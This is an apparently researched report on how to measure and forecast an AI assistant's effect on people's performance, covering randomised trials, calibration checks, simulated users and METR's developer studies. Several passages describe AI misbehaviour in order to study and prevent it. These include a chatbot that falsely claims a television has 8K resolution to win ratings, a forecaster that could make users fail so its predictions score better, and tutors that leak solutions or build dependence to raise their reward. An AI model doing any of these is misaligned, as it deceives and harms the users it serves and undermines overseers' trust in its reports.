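The assistant has to stay silent in randomly chosen cases. If it stayed silent only when people seemed capable, the unaided results would come mostly from capable people, and help would look less useful than it is.

Each case has only one observed result, so the model has to learn from similar cases. Let Y be the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and x everything the assistant knew beforehand. The uplift for cases like x is then

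uplift(x) = E[Y | help, x] − E[Y | no help, x]

where E means the average. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect. Suppose a developer collects 400 cases, half from beginners and half from experts, and a coin flip decides who gets help:

| Group | Right without help | Right with help | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +30 points |
| Experts | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | −10 points |
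| Everyone | 130 of 200 | 150 of 200 | +10 points |

If the model helped everyone, 75% of answers would be right, compared with 80% if it helped only the beginners, because the experts would stay at 90%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an average effect near zero can hide large gains in some groups and large losses in others.

Even with 200 cases, the estimate for the experts has a standard error of 5 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 20 points to almost no loss. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take 25 times as many cases, or 5,000 from experts alone. A general assistant would also need separate estimates for different tasks and kinds of help. A language model might need less data if it can apply what it learns from one kind of case to another, but someone would have to test that.

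To fit the difference directly, the developer gives each case a label whose average equals the uplift. If a coin flip decides whether help is given, a right answer with help counts +2, a right answer without help counts −2, and a wrong answer counts 0. For the experts, the average is (160 − 180)/200, or −0.1, which is the same loss of 10 points. These labels are very noisy, which raises the standard error to 13 points. Subtracting the experts' overall success rate of 85% from each result before doubling brings it back to about 5 points. With the direct method, the model can be fitted mainly to whatever changes the effect of help, rather than to everything that makes a task easy or hard.

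Squared error is one scoring rule that favours honest forecasts. If a person has a 70% chance of being right, a forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so training would push the model to exaggerate. Each case can test only one of the model's two forecasts, either the one with its help or the one without it.

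### Which parts have been tried

Every randomised trial of AI help carries out the first two steps, and some estimate uplift for different kinds of people. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who were sorted into five groups by earlier performance. Access to an AI assistant reduced the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by 4.0% to 11.5% in every group. It significantly shortened the whole chat in only two groups, by 5.9% for the weakest workers and 2.3% for the middle group.

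*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a different pattern from a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Students with stronger prior knowledge were more likely to use the AI actively and critically, and they tended to gain more. A forecaster trained on the Alibaba data might therefore get the direction wrong in a classroom.

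Searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no language model trained and tested on forecasting its own uplift. Companies may have tried it without publishing the results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar question about software, with a model that estimates how much a proposed machine-learning experiment would improve on a reference version.

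The closest work on conversations is *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small assistant to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise until it predicted a satisfied reply or reached a limit. A larger language model played the user. After each training conversation, the researchers also asked the simulated user how it would have replied to the discarded drafts, and trained the assistant to predict those replies too.

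On mathematics problems, this assistant reached the right answer 79.6% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a version that had only ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher score. The assistant's predictions of replies also became more accurate with training. A simulated user can supply counterfactual replies, which are replies to drafts that the user never saw. But the assistant learned to predict what a user would write, and uplift depends on how well the user does compared with working alone.

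The forecaster could be a separate model from the assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. When the models were given a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with what they went on to do. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the same models' behaviour from the same records with a correlation of 0.28. The useful information was in the records, so a developer might do better to train a separate forecaster on recorded outcomes than to ask the assistant about itself.

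### Reporting uplift and producing it

Training a model to report uplift is different from rewarding it for producing uplift. A model trained to report uplift earns a good score for correctly forecasting a loss of 10 points. A model rewarded for producing uplift earns a good score only if people do better, and it may never learn to state by how much.

A model that is rewarded for accurate forecasts and also controls the help could improve its score by making people's results more predictable, even if that meant making them fail. When a person has a 70% chance of success, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. Lowering that chance to 10% reduces the error to 0.09. A developer can avoid this problem by training the forecaster on a fixed assistant, so that the forecasting score never affects the help.

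Researchers have rewarded models for helping another AI succeed. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to advise an AI agent partway through a task. At a given point in the task, they generated 16 pieces of advice and had the agent continue separately with each one. They rewarded the advisor when the agent succeeded. With the trained advisor's help, the agent correctly answered 46.9% of questions that required combining several passages, up from 21.6% without advice, and completed 49.7% of simulated household tasks, up from 23.8%.

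They also tried rewarding the difference between the agent's result with advice and its result from the same point without advice. This was not clearly better, though they tested it on only 20 tasks. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) compared similar rewards for models that follow written guidance and also found that none was consistently best.

Subtracting the unadvised result should make little difference, because at any given point that result is the same whichever advice the model gives, so the subtraction doesn't change which advice is best. It matters when the model can stay silent, because even the best available advice may be worse than none. In the same study, advice from Kimi K3, a much larger model without this training, reduced another model's success on airline customer-service tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%.

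This set-up would also suit a first attempt at forecasting uplift, because an experimenter can restart an AI agent from the same point many times, with and without advice, and measure the uplift for that one case closely. Polezhaev and colleagues didn't ask their advisor to forecast uplift. They warn that on tasks simple enough to solve in one go, an advisor may learn to solve the task and tell the agent to copy the answer.

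### Feedback after the consequences

When training models to help people, developers usually rely on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, and training favours the replies they prefer. Most raters judge a reply before they know how the advice turned out.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the user does after a conversation and what follows. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome. In the main example, a shopper asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A chatbot that falsely says a television has 8K resolution may get a good rating right after the conversation, but a bad one after the shopper has bought the television.

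In training, language models played both the shopper and the evaluator. The researchers then tested two versions of the chatbot on 200 people:

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average value of the choice | Buyers who returned the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

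A product that failed to meet the shopper's requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had 0. A suitable product had a value of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one. On average, people who used the first chatbot would therefore have been better off buying nothing, but the ratings they gave before the outcome did not reflect this.

The method measures the assisted outcome more accurately, but it doesn't measure uplift. Nobody shopped without a chatbot, so there is no way to know how people would have done alone. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't rate the chatbot lower for talking them out of a good purchase. This kind of feedback can detect cases where help spoiled the outcome but miss opportunities that people passed up because of it.

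### Leaving people the decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, which roughly means how much the programmer's next action affects what happens later. This approach avoids estimating H or T. If anyone could guess the next line of code, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. When several continuations are plausible, the programmer has a real decision to make, and the assistant should stop.

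To build the training data, the researchers used a language model to judge how predictable each continuation of an existing program was. They kept the longest stretch that stayed above a likelihood threshold and trained the assistant to suggest only that stretch. The method needed no ratings and no record of whether programs worked. A language model had written even the training programs, as solutions to 4,138 competition problems.

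In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to one that suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. The preferred assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

Everyone in the study first worked on the problem alone for 25 minutes and then continued with each assistant for 15, so the benefit of help can't be separated from the benefit of extra time. The study also reported preferences and editing behaviour rather than whether people solved more. Predictability is also a poor guide to which work people should do themselves. A language model may easily predict a line that a beginner still needs to practise writing.

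### Simulated users who learn too easily

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so developers often train assistants on simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting assistants are better for real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT.

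In the study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing and chose between side-by-side replies from two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

The first assistant's training scores had suggested otherwise, rising from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with its own role-playing simulator. It scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, so it had apparently learned to suit one artificial user. In an automated test, using a larger simulator produced a clear further gain only when the simulator was fine-tuned. This fits the finding that the simulator built from ChatBench's conversations became useful only after fine-tuning.

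*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes user simulators that also supply the reward, whereas most other methods use a second language model as a judge. Before writing each message, the simulator privately rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. An assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of the requirements in a set of real user tasks, compared with 41.1% for one trained with an external judge and 28.8% for the untrained assistant. The method used less than half the computing power of training with an external judge. But the researchers did not test the assistant on people, and the reward is an estimate of satisfaction. People can be satisfied with help that has made them worse off.

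Some evidence suggests that simulator training can improve people's results as well as their preference ratings. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), 76 people gave requests to assistants that could ask them questions. With the assistant trained in simulation, the final results matched a reference more closely than with the untrained one, and each round took an average of 440 seconds instead of 534. Both groups had an assistant, so the comparison doesn't show whether either group did better than people working alone.

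A simulated user who is too capable would distort both parts of an uplift forecast, the success rate without help and the success rate with it. Suppose a real person solves 40% of problems alone, 50% with a hint and 70% with a full explanation, while a simulated person solves 80% alone and 95% with either kind of help. A forecaster trained on the simulation would predict an uplift of 15 points for both kinds of help, when the true uplift is 10 points for a hint and 30 for a full explanation. An assistant trained on that forecast would get no more reward for a full explanation than for a hint.

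Yang and colleagues came close to testing the two halves separately. They scored their simulated students on how well they matched a real student's unaided answers, and on whether they corrected a wrong answer after guidance. In chess, their simulators made the recommended correction 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 playing the student. But the second score measures how teachable the simulator is, not how realistic, because a simulated student who learns from every hint gets a perfect score whatever the real student would have done. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there was no response from a real student to compare.

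They then used a simulated student to train a chess tutor. Competitive players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The best tutor's reward also included separate checks on facts and teaching style, so the better simulator may not account for all of the improvement. Nobody measured whether learners played better after reading the explanations.

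### Outcomes that arrive months later

For a student, the result that matters may be a grade at the end of term. By then, the student may have had a hundred conversations with the assistant, and a developer can't tell from one grade which of them helped. The developer would also get far fewer grades than conversations, and may have replaced the model before the grades arrive.

The usual shortcut is a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later result, as a practice test might predict an exam score. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) examines surrogates that are themselves AI predictions, such as a heart-failure risk calculated from an electrocardiogram. If researchers have the true outcomes for some patients, they can correct errors in their estimate of the average effect. But they can't use this method to get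 the unbiased estimates of individual effects that an assistant would need.

A badly chosen surrogate could teach a model the opposite of what its developer intended. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had an AI's help finished a round of a board game with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without it. In later rounds without the AI, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had scored higher with it tended to score lower. A developer who used assisted scores to stand in for later skill would have rewarded conversations that tended to be followed by worse unassisted play.

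### When dependence raises the reward

Uplift grows if T rises, but also if H falls. Suppose two people start out solving 60% of problems alone. One uses an assistant that always gives answers, and the other uses one that teaches. Some months later, their results are:

| Assistant | Alone, at the start | Alone, now | With help, now | Uplift now | With help now, minus alone at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
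| Gives answers | 60 | 40 | 80 | +40 | +20 |
| Teaches | 60 | 75 | 85 | +10 | +25 |

The first person has become worse at working alone, so the assistant's uplift looks four times as large. The +40 is a correct forecast, because this person's score will fall by 40 points if they lose access tomorrow. But using it as a reward would favour the assistant that made its user dependent. A model could learn to create dependence only if its training covered repeated use by the same people, because one reply has little effect on a baseline measured in the same conversation. A company could make the same mistake without any reinforcement learning if it compared versions of its product by current uplift.

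Withholding help at random in single cases doesn't prevent this, because it measures what people can do alone after months of use. The fractions trials found that unaided performance can fall after a single session with an AI, but it can also rise. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people practised with or without an AI and then made diagnoses with or without one. People who never had the AI were right 67.8% of the time, and those who had it only during practice were right 71.0%.

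People who had the AI throughout scored 81.3%, which was 10.3 points higher than people who had only practised with it and 13.5 points higher than people who had never used it. The current baseline is the group that only practised with the AI, so it understates the benefit when an assistant teaches and overstates it when an assistant creates dependence.

One remedy is to measure the baseline before the help begins. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) did this in *The Assistance Dilemma*, where they trained AI mathematics tutors on a simulated student. They wrote a variant of each problem with different numbers or a different story, and the student attempted the variant 16 times before any lesson. The tutor then taught the original problem. Afterwards the student tried the variant again, seeing its own messages from the lesson but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward was the student's improvement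 divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 40% to 55% counted as 15/60, or 0.25.

The tutor couldn't raise its reward by lowering the baseline, and giving away the answer to the original problem brought no direct benefit. But in tests, the smallest tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of lessons when it was rewarded only for improvement, and in 31% when the researchers also penalised giving away solutions and making false statements. The improvement was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25 respectively, so rewarding improvement alone gave the tutor no reason to stop giving away solutions.

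The reward also covered only one problem, so it did not count how letting students work alone would help them on later problems. After training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped asking them to work independently. The simulated student could not become dependent on the tutor, because nothing it learned or forgot lasted beyond the lesson. The experiment therefore shows how to build a fixed baseline, but not whether it prevents dependence in people.

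Keeping the baseline at the user's starting score removes the reward for weakening people, but doesn't penalise it. In the table, the assistant that gives answers still earns +20 over that baseline, although its user's unaided score has fallen by 20 points. If later skill matters, the developer has to retest people without the assistant and reward the change in their unaided scores, which would be −20 for this assistant and +15 for the other.

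Comparing a student's scores before and after using an AI teaching assistant can mislead, because people also improve without AI. If a student rose from 60 to 75 with the assistant while similar students who never had one rose from 60 to 80, the student lost 5 points by using it. To find this out, the developer needs a randomly chosen group that goes without the assistant for the whole period, and those people miss out if it would have helped them.

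## How to check a model's forecasts of its own effect

After training a model to forecast uplift, a developer still has to check whether the forecasts are right. Like the training, this check requires withholding help in randomly chosen cases. But the cases have to be new, and the developer has to record the model's forecast for each one before anyone knows the result.

### Comparing forecasts with measured uplift

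For each case, the model records how much it expects its help to change the person's chance of success. A random draw then decides whether the person gets the help. Once the results are in, the developer groups the cases by forecast and, within each group, subtracts the success rate without help from the success rate with it. Here is an invented result, with 2,000 helped and 2,000 unhelped cases in each group:

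| Forecast uplift | Right without help | Right with help | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 88% | 84% | −4 points |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| +10 points | 66% | 71% | +5 points |
| +20 points | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

This model puts the groups in the right order but roughly doubles the size of the effects. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explain that this exaggeration is common because flexible models often fit chance patterns in their training data as if they were real effects. The developer could correct it by halving every forecast, which would change some decisions. If an interruption is as bad as losing 7 points of accuracy, the uncorrected model would help people in the +10 group even though they gain only 5.

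A result with the wrong sign would be more serious. If people in the −10 group had gained 4 points, the model would be recommending against giving help that was useful.

The same data can also show which part of a forecast was wrong. Suppose the model had predicted 88% without help and 78% with it for the cases in the top row. Its estimate of the unaided result would be correct, and the whole error would come from its estimate of the assisted result.

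Small groups make forecasts look less accurate than they are. With 100 helped and 100 unhelped cases and a success rate of about 75%, measured uplift has a standard error of 6 points, so even a perfect forecaster would typically seem off by about that much. Xu and Yadlowsky point out that most trials are only large enough to estimate the average effect and perhaps the effect in a few subgroups, which limits how finely anyone can group the forecasts.

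They also offer a partial remedy that uses noisy labels, like the +2, −2 and 0 from training. They calculate the gap between each case's label and its forecast, then multiply it by the average gap among the other cases in its group. Random errors in the two gaps are unrelated and cancel out on average, while a real error in the forecasts shows up in both.

The developer also has to decide what counts as passing. A rule that passes any model without a statistically significant error would reward small trials, since they rarely find anything significant. Xu and Yadlowsky recommend choosing the largest tolerable error in advance, then passing the model only if the data make a larger error unlikely.

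A rough version of this comparison exists for people's forecasts. In METR's second study of software developers, which began in August 2025, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) split the tasks by these estimates. AI sped up work by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

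This is weak evidence that the developers had some idea of where AI would help. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after experimenting to find one that gave a larger difference, and it reported no margin of error. Longer tasks are also more likely to offer an hour's saving, so the two groups probably differed in task length as well as expected benefit. A proper test would fix the groups and the analysis before collecting data.

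### Catching a model that only hedges

A model could pass the calibration test without using any information about the person or the question beyond its topic. Suppose an assistant's help lowers accuracy by an average of 4 points on tax questions and raises it by an average of 12 points on programming questions. A model that forecasts −4 for every tax question and +12 for every programming question is perfectly calibrated, but it would attach the same warning to all tax advice.

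The developer can expose this by building a simple predictor that uses only the type of task and forecasts the average uplift for that type. The model's forecasts should be more accurate than the predictor's. If both forecast the same cases, the one with the smaller average squared distance from the noisy labels is better, though it may take many cases to tell them apart.

Checking forecasts within a single type of task also helps. Suppose the model forecasts an uplift of −12 for half of the tax questions and +4 for the other half. If the measured uplift is −4 in both halves, the model has learned that its tax help is poor overall but is guessing how the effect varies from case to case. If the measured figures are −11 and +3, it has picked up something about the particular person or question.

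An accurate forecast helps the user only if it changes what the assistant does. Before the random draw, the model should also record whether it would give a full answer, give a hint or stay silent. If it would give a full answer in 900 of 1,000 cases where it forecasts a loss of 10 points, its forecasts aren't guiding its behaviour. There is reason to expect this, because GPT-5.2 kept interrupting every debugging attempt in INT-BENCH even when told to intervene only if truly necessary.

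A model's forecasts can match its behaviour without influencing it, because the model may decide what to do and then write a forecast to match. The developer can test for this by supplying the forecast, showing the assistant +10 in some conversations and −10 in others that are otherwise identical. If the assistant behaves the same way in both, the forecast isn't influencing its behaviour.

During the main calibration test, neither the person nor the copy of the model that writes the help should see the forecast. A person who reads that the help will probably hurt may treat it differently, and a model that has predicted failure may write a worse answer.

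### How many cases the test needs

Small changes in accuracy take a lot of data to detect. Let *p₁* be the success rate without help and *p₂* the rate with it. The number of cases needed in each arm of the trial (with help and without) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which is the usual standard. If help lowers accuracy from 75% to 73%, then

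n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1971) / 0.0004 ≈ 7,500

The trial therefore needs about 15,000 cases in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

| Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 330 |
| 75% | 70% | 1,250 |
| 75% | 73% | 7,500 |
| 75% | 74% | 30,000 |

These figures are for one group of forecasts, and a test with five groups needs five times as many cases to measure each group this precisely. Showing that uplift is 2 points lower in one half of the cases than in the other takes about 60,000 cases in total, four times as many as detecting a 2-point effect overall. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to plan such comparisons in advance. It also proposes a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the 7,500 to nearly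 13,000.

Good predictions of the results can reduce the number of cases a trial needs. If they account for 20% of the variation in who succeeds, the trial can subtract that part and would need only about 6,000 cases per arm. But 15,000 questions from 150 people provide less information than one question each from 15,000 people, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

A popular chatbot quickly accumulates 15,000 conversations, but somebody has to establish the right answer in each, and in many conversations nobody can. When experts do long tasks, it is hard to get enough cases in the first place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that uplift studies need large samples even though the experiments are often long. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five people tried to reproduce the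 results of 20 research papers, with and without AI agents. The agents had a statistically significant benefit. But a calibration test depends on variation in the benefit, for example between research fields, and the trial was too small for a serious look at whether there was any.

### What randomisation cannot show

Even a trial with unlimited cases would not reveal how many people the help harmed. For the X-ray reader, who gets 70% right alone and 75% right with help, the share of spoiled cases could still be anywhere from 0% to 25%. These are the two extremes:

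| Out of 100 cases | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Right with or without help | 70 | 45 |
| Right only without help (harmed) | 0 | 25 |
| Right only with help (rescued) | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong with or without help | 25 | 0 |

Both columns give 70 right answers without help and 75 with it, so a randomised trial can't tell them apart. In general, if *s* is the share of cases that help spoiled, and H and T are also written as shares,

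max(0, H − T) ≤ s ≤ min(H, 1 − T)

The upper limit holds because in every spoiled case, the person would have been right alone but was wrong with help. The lower limit is above zero only when help reduces the success rate. If the rate falls by 10 percentage points, for example, help must have spoiled at least 10 cases in every hundred.

Kallus shows that information about the cases can narrow the range. Consider the beginners who improved from 40% to 70% with help and the experts who fell from 90% to 80%. If each group makes up half of the cases, overall accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, and the formula implies that help harmed between 0% and 25% of cases. Applying it to each group separately gives 0% to 30% for beginners and 10% to 20% for experts. The average is 5% to 25%, so help must have harmed at least 5% of all cases.

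A model's forecasts can also identify groups of cases where its help does harm on average. If the true uplift is −10 points among the cases where the model forecast a loss, at least a tenth of those cases went wrong because of the help. The better the model is at finding such groups, the more harm the trial can prove. But no trial can show that the forecast was right for any particular person in the group.

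Good forecasts don't guarantee harmless help either. Suppose an assistant helps only the beginners, who gain 30 points on average. It could still be causing failures in up to 30% of their cases, or 15% of all cases. Kallus proves that the trial could determine the share exactly only if, either with help or without it, everyone in a group was bound to succeed or everyone was bound to fail.

### Asking people to answer first

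An experimenter can fill in more of the table by having people answer alone and then revise with the AI's help, as some of the ChatBench participants did. But a person's revised answer may differ from the one they would have given if they had used the AI from the start. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments that compared the two orders. People who see the AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, but they rely on it too much. Answering first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but experts who answer first make less use of the AI's advice even when it is more accurate than they are.

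In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists checked images for abnormalities. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others had to make a provisional decision first. The researchers had expected people to anchor on a starting opinion, but saw little sign of this for life-threatening findings.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that doctors who worked in sequence with an AI agreed with it more than doctors who worked alongside it throughout, and neither group was clearly more accurate. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, but only 11 doctors took part, and all three trainees were in the group that worked alongside the AI. The safest reading is that the size of the effect of answering first on behaviour, and perhaps its direction, depends on the task and the people.

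The design also cannot detect one kind of harm. Help can lower people's performance by leading them to do less of their own work, but in this test they must answer before getting help, so they have already done that work.

A trial with four randomly assigned groups would help measure the effect of the AI's help. One group would work alone, one would go straight to the AI, one would answer before seeing the AI's help, and one would answer and then reconsider without help. The last group is needed because people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one on their own. If 4% of right answers turn wrong in that group and 10% do so in the group that sees the AI's help after answering, the help accounts for only about 6 of those 10 percentage points. Comparing the group that answered before seeing the help with the group that went straight to the AI would show how much answering first changed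 the result.

None of this works for tasks that people can't do twice. For example, a programmer who has already fixed a bug alone can't fix it again with help.

### When people won't work without AI

The designs so far assume that people will agree to work without help for half of the trial. METR found that fewer of them do. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced that their second study of developers had become an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. As in their 2025 trial, they chose at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. The second study covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before.

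The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) believes the true savings were probably larger, because the tasks and people that AI would have helped most were missing from the study.

More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

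If developers hold back tasks where AI would save the most time, the measured saving will be too low. Suppose 100 tasks are equally long, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 26%. If developers hold back half of the tasks with large savings, the measured average falls to 20%, and a model that correctly forecast 26% would look too optimistic. If they held back all 40, nobody could check the forecasts of a 50% saving.

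Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the random draw required them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks, comparing only finished tasks makes working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran AI agents in the background while doing something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the method "now unreliable".

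METR listed several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which ones to submit. METR could also randomly assign developers to use AI for everything or not at all, but even more people might then refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Questionnaires avoid all of these problems but rely on people's own impressions. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and METR gave reasons to doubt a figure that large.

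### Using an older model as the baseline

In November 2026, METR tried a study design in which every participant has AI help. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the pilot. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program, a script for fine-tuning a model, run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

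Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and they had less reason to drop out. But the comparison no longer shows whether either model is better than nothing. It measures only the difference between the two models' uplifts:

(T_new − H) − (T_old − H) = T_new − T_old

When a trial compares a new model with an old one, the unaided result, H, cancels out. Suppose people score 60 with the old model and 66 with the new one. Both models help if those people would have scored 50 alone, but if they would have scored 70, both do harm, though the new one does less. The measured gain would be 6 points either way. Any harm that both models cause equally, such as a loss of skill, would not show up.

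An earlier trial that compared the old model with no AI could supply the old model's uplift. If that trial found a loss of 10 points, the new model's uplift would be −4. But this assumes that the people and tasks are alike in both trials and that H has stayed the same. After a year of working with AI, people may have become better or worse at working without it.

A single task also can't show whether a model knows which tasks its help suits, or how having AI changes the work people choose. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work, and shows that the three can differ substantially. For example, someone may save a lot of time on charts that they would never have bothered to make by hand.

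The design can still expose bad forecasts if they compare the new model with the old one. For each of many tasks, the new model would predict how much better or worse people will do with it than with the old model. A developer could check these predictions in the usual way, by grouping similar ones and measuring the actual difference in each group. Passing would be useful evidence that the model can predict how its help compares with the old model's, but it would not show whether people would be better off with no help at all.

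### Effects that appear later

To measure effects on later skill, a trial has to randomise people rather than questions, because one exam score reflects a whole term's work. The forecast should also cover months of help, for example that a student's chance of passing the June exam unaided will be 2 percentage points lower if they study with this assistant than if they study without it.

Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 75% to 73% would then take 7,500 students with the assistant and 7,500 without. Students in the same class share teachers and swap answers, so the study may need to randomise whole classes. Under typical assumptions (25 students in a class, with a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' results), randomising by class multiplies the number by 3.4, to more than 25,000 students in each group.

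In a trial that lasts months, it is hard to keep the control group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about this problem, and about models that change during a study. If 30% of the control group used an equivalent chatbot at home, the measured effect would shrink by 30% and the trial would need about twice as many people. In practice, only very large school systems or companies could run a trial large enough to detect a 2-point change in later skill. Smaller trials could still detect losses as large as the 17% fall in exam scores that Bastani and colleagues found.

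### Whether it is fair to withhold help

Withholding help at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the help does any good. It is indefensible when someone asks about chest pain. For many ordinary requests, there is enough evidence that help can hurt to make its benefit uncertain, and withholding one answer does little harm.

A calibration test must include cases where the model is confident that its help would be valuable. One compromise is to withhold help in 5% of those cases instead of half. Fewer people miss out at any one time, but the trial needs about five times as many cases for the same precision. The experimenter could also delay the help, recording the person's unaided answer before giving them the AI's.

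Checking a forecast of harm means giving some people help that the model predicts will hurt them. Assistants already give that help to everyone who asks, so a trial that withheld it from half of those people would reduce the expected harm. The case for continuing the trial weakens as evidence builds up, and the experimenters should decide beforehand how much evidence would make them stop.

People should also know that they are taking part in a study. A company could ask users to join one in which the assistant sometimes withholds help without saying why each time. Consent makes the results a little less representative, since volunteers may differ from other users and may prepare for the assistant to withhold help. It is still worth requiring, because a student who loses help the night before an exam without knowing about the study has a legitimate complaint, whatever the average uplift turns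 out to be.

### Who should run the test

A large test is hardly possible without the company that makes the assistant, which has the users, the records and the ability to switch help off. The company also has an obvious interest in the result, and could try several ways of grouping the forecasts and publish the most flattering one. An honest analyst might do something similar by settling on a cut-off that shows the clearest difference.

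*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out levels of openness for such trials. Researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and code, have an independent party verify both, and finally have others repeat the work. Verification includes checking that the researchers registered a complete plan before collecting data. The paper cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that reanalyses of the same data reach the original conclusion 74% of the time but closely match the original figures only 34%. A calibration test depends on the figures, so a second analysis of its data would be especially valuable.

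Outside access has limits, as another METR project shows. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't judge most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

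Dividing the work of an uplift test among several organizations could make the test depend less on trust. The company would send each forecast to an outside evaluator, who would then make the random draw. Where possible, a school or employer would supply the results, because it has its own reasons to want them right. The evaluator would then publish a table of the forecasts and the measured uplift. The table would reveal very little about how the model works, so the company would find it hard to justify redacting it.
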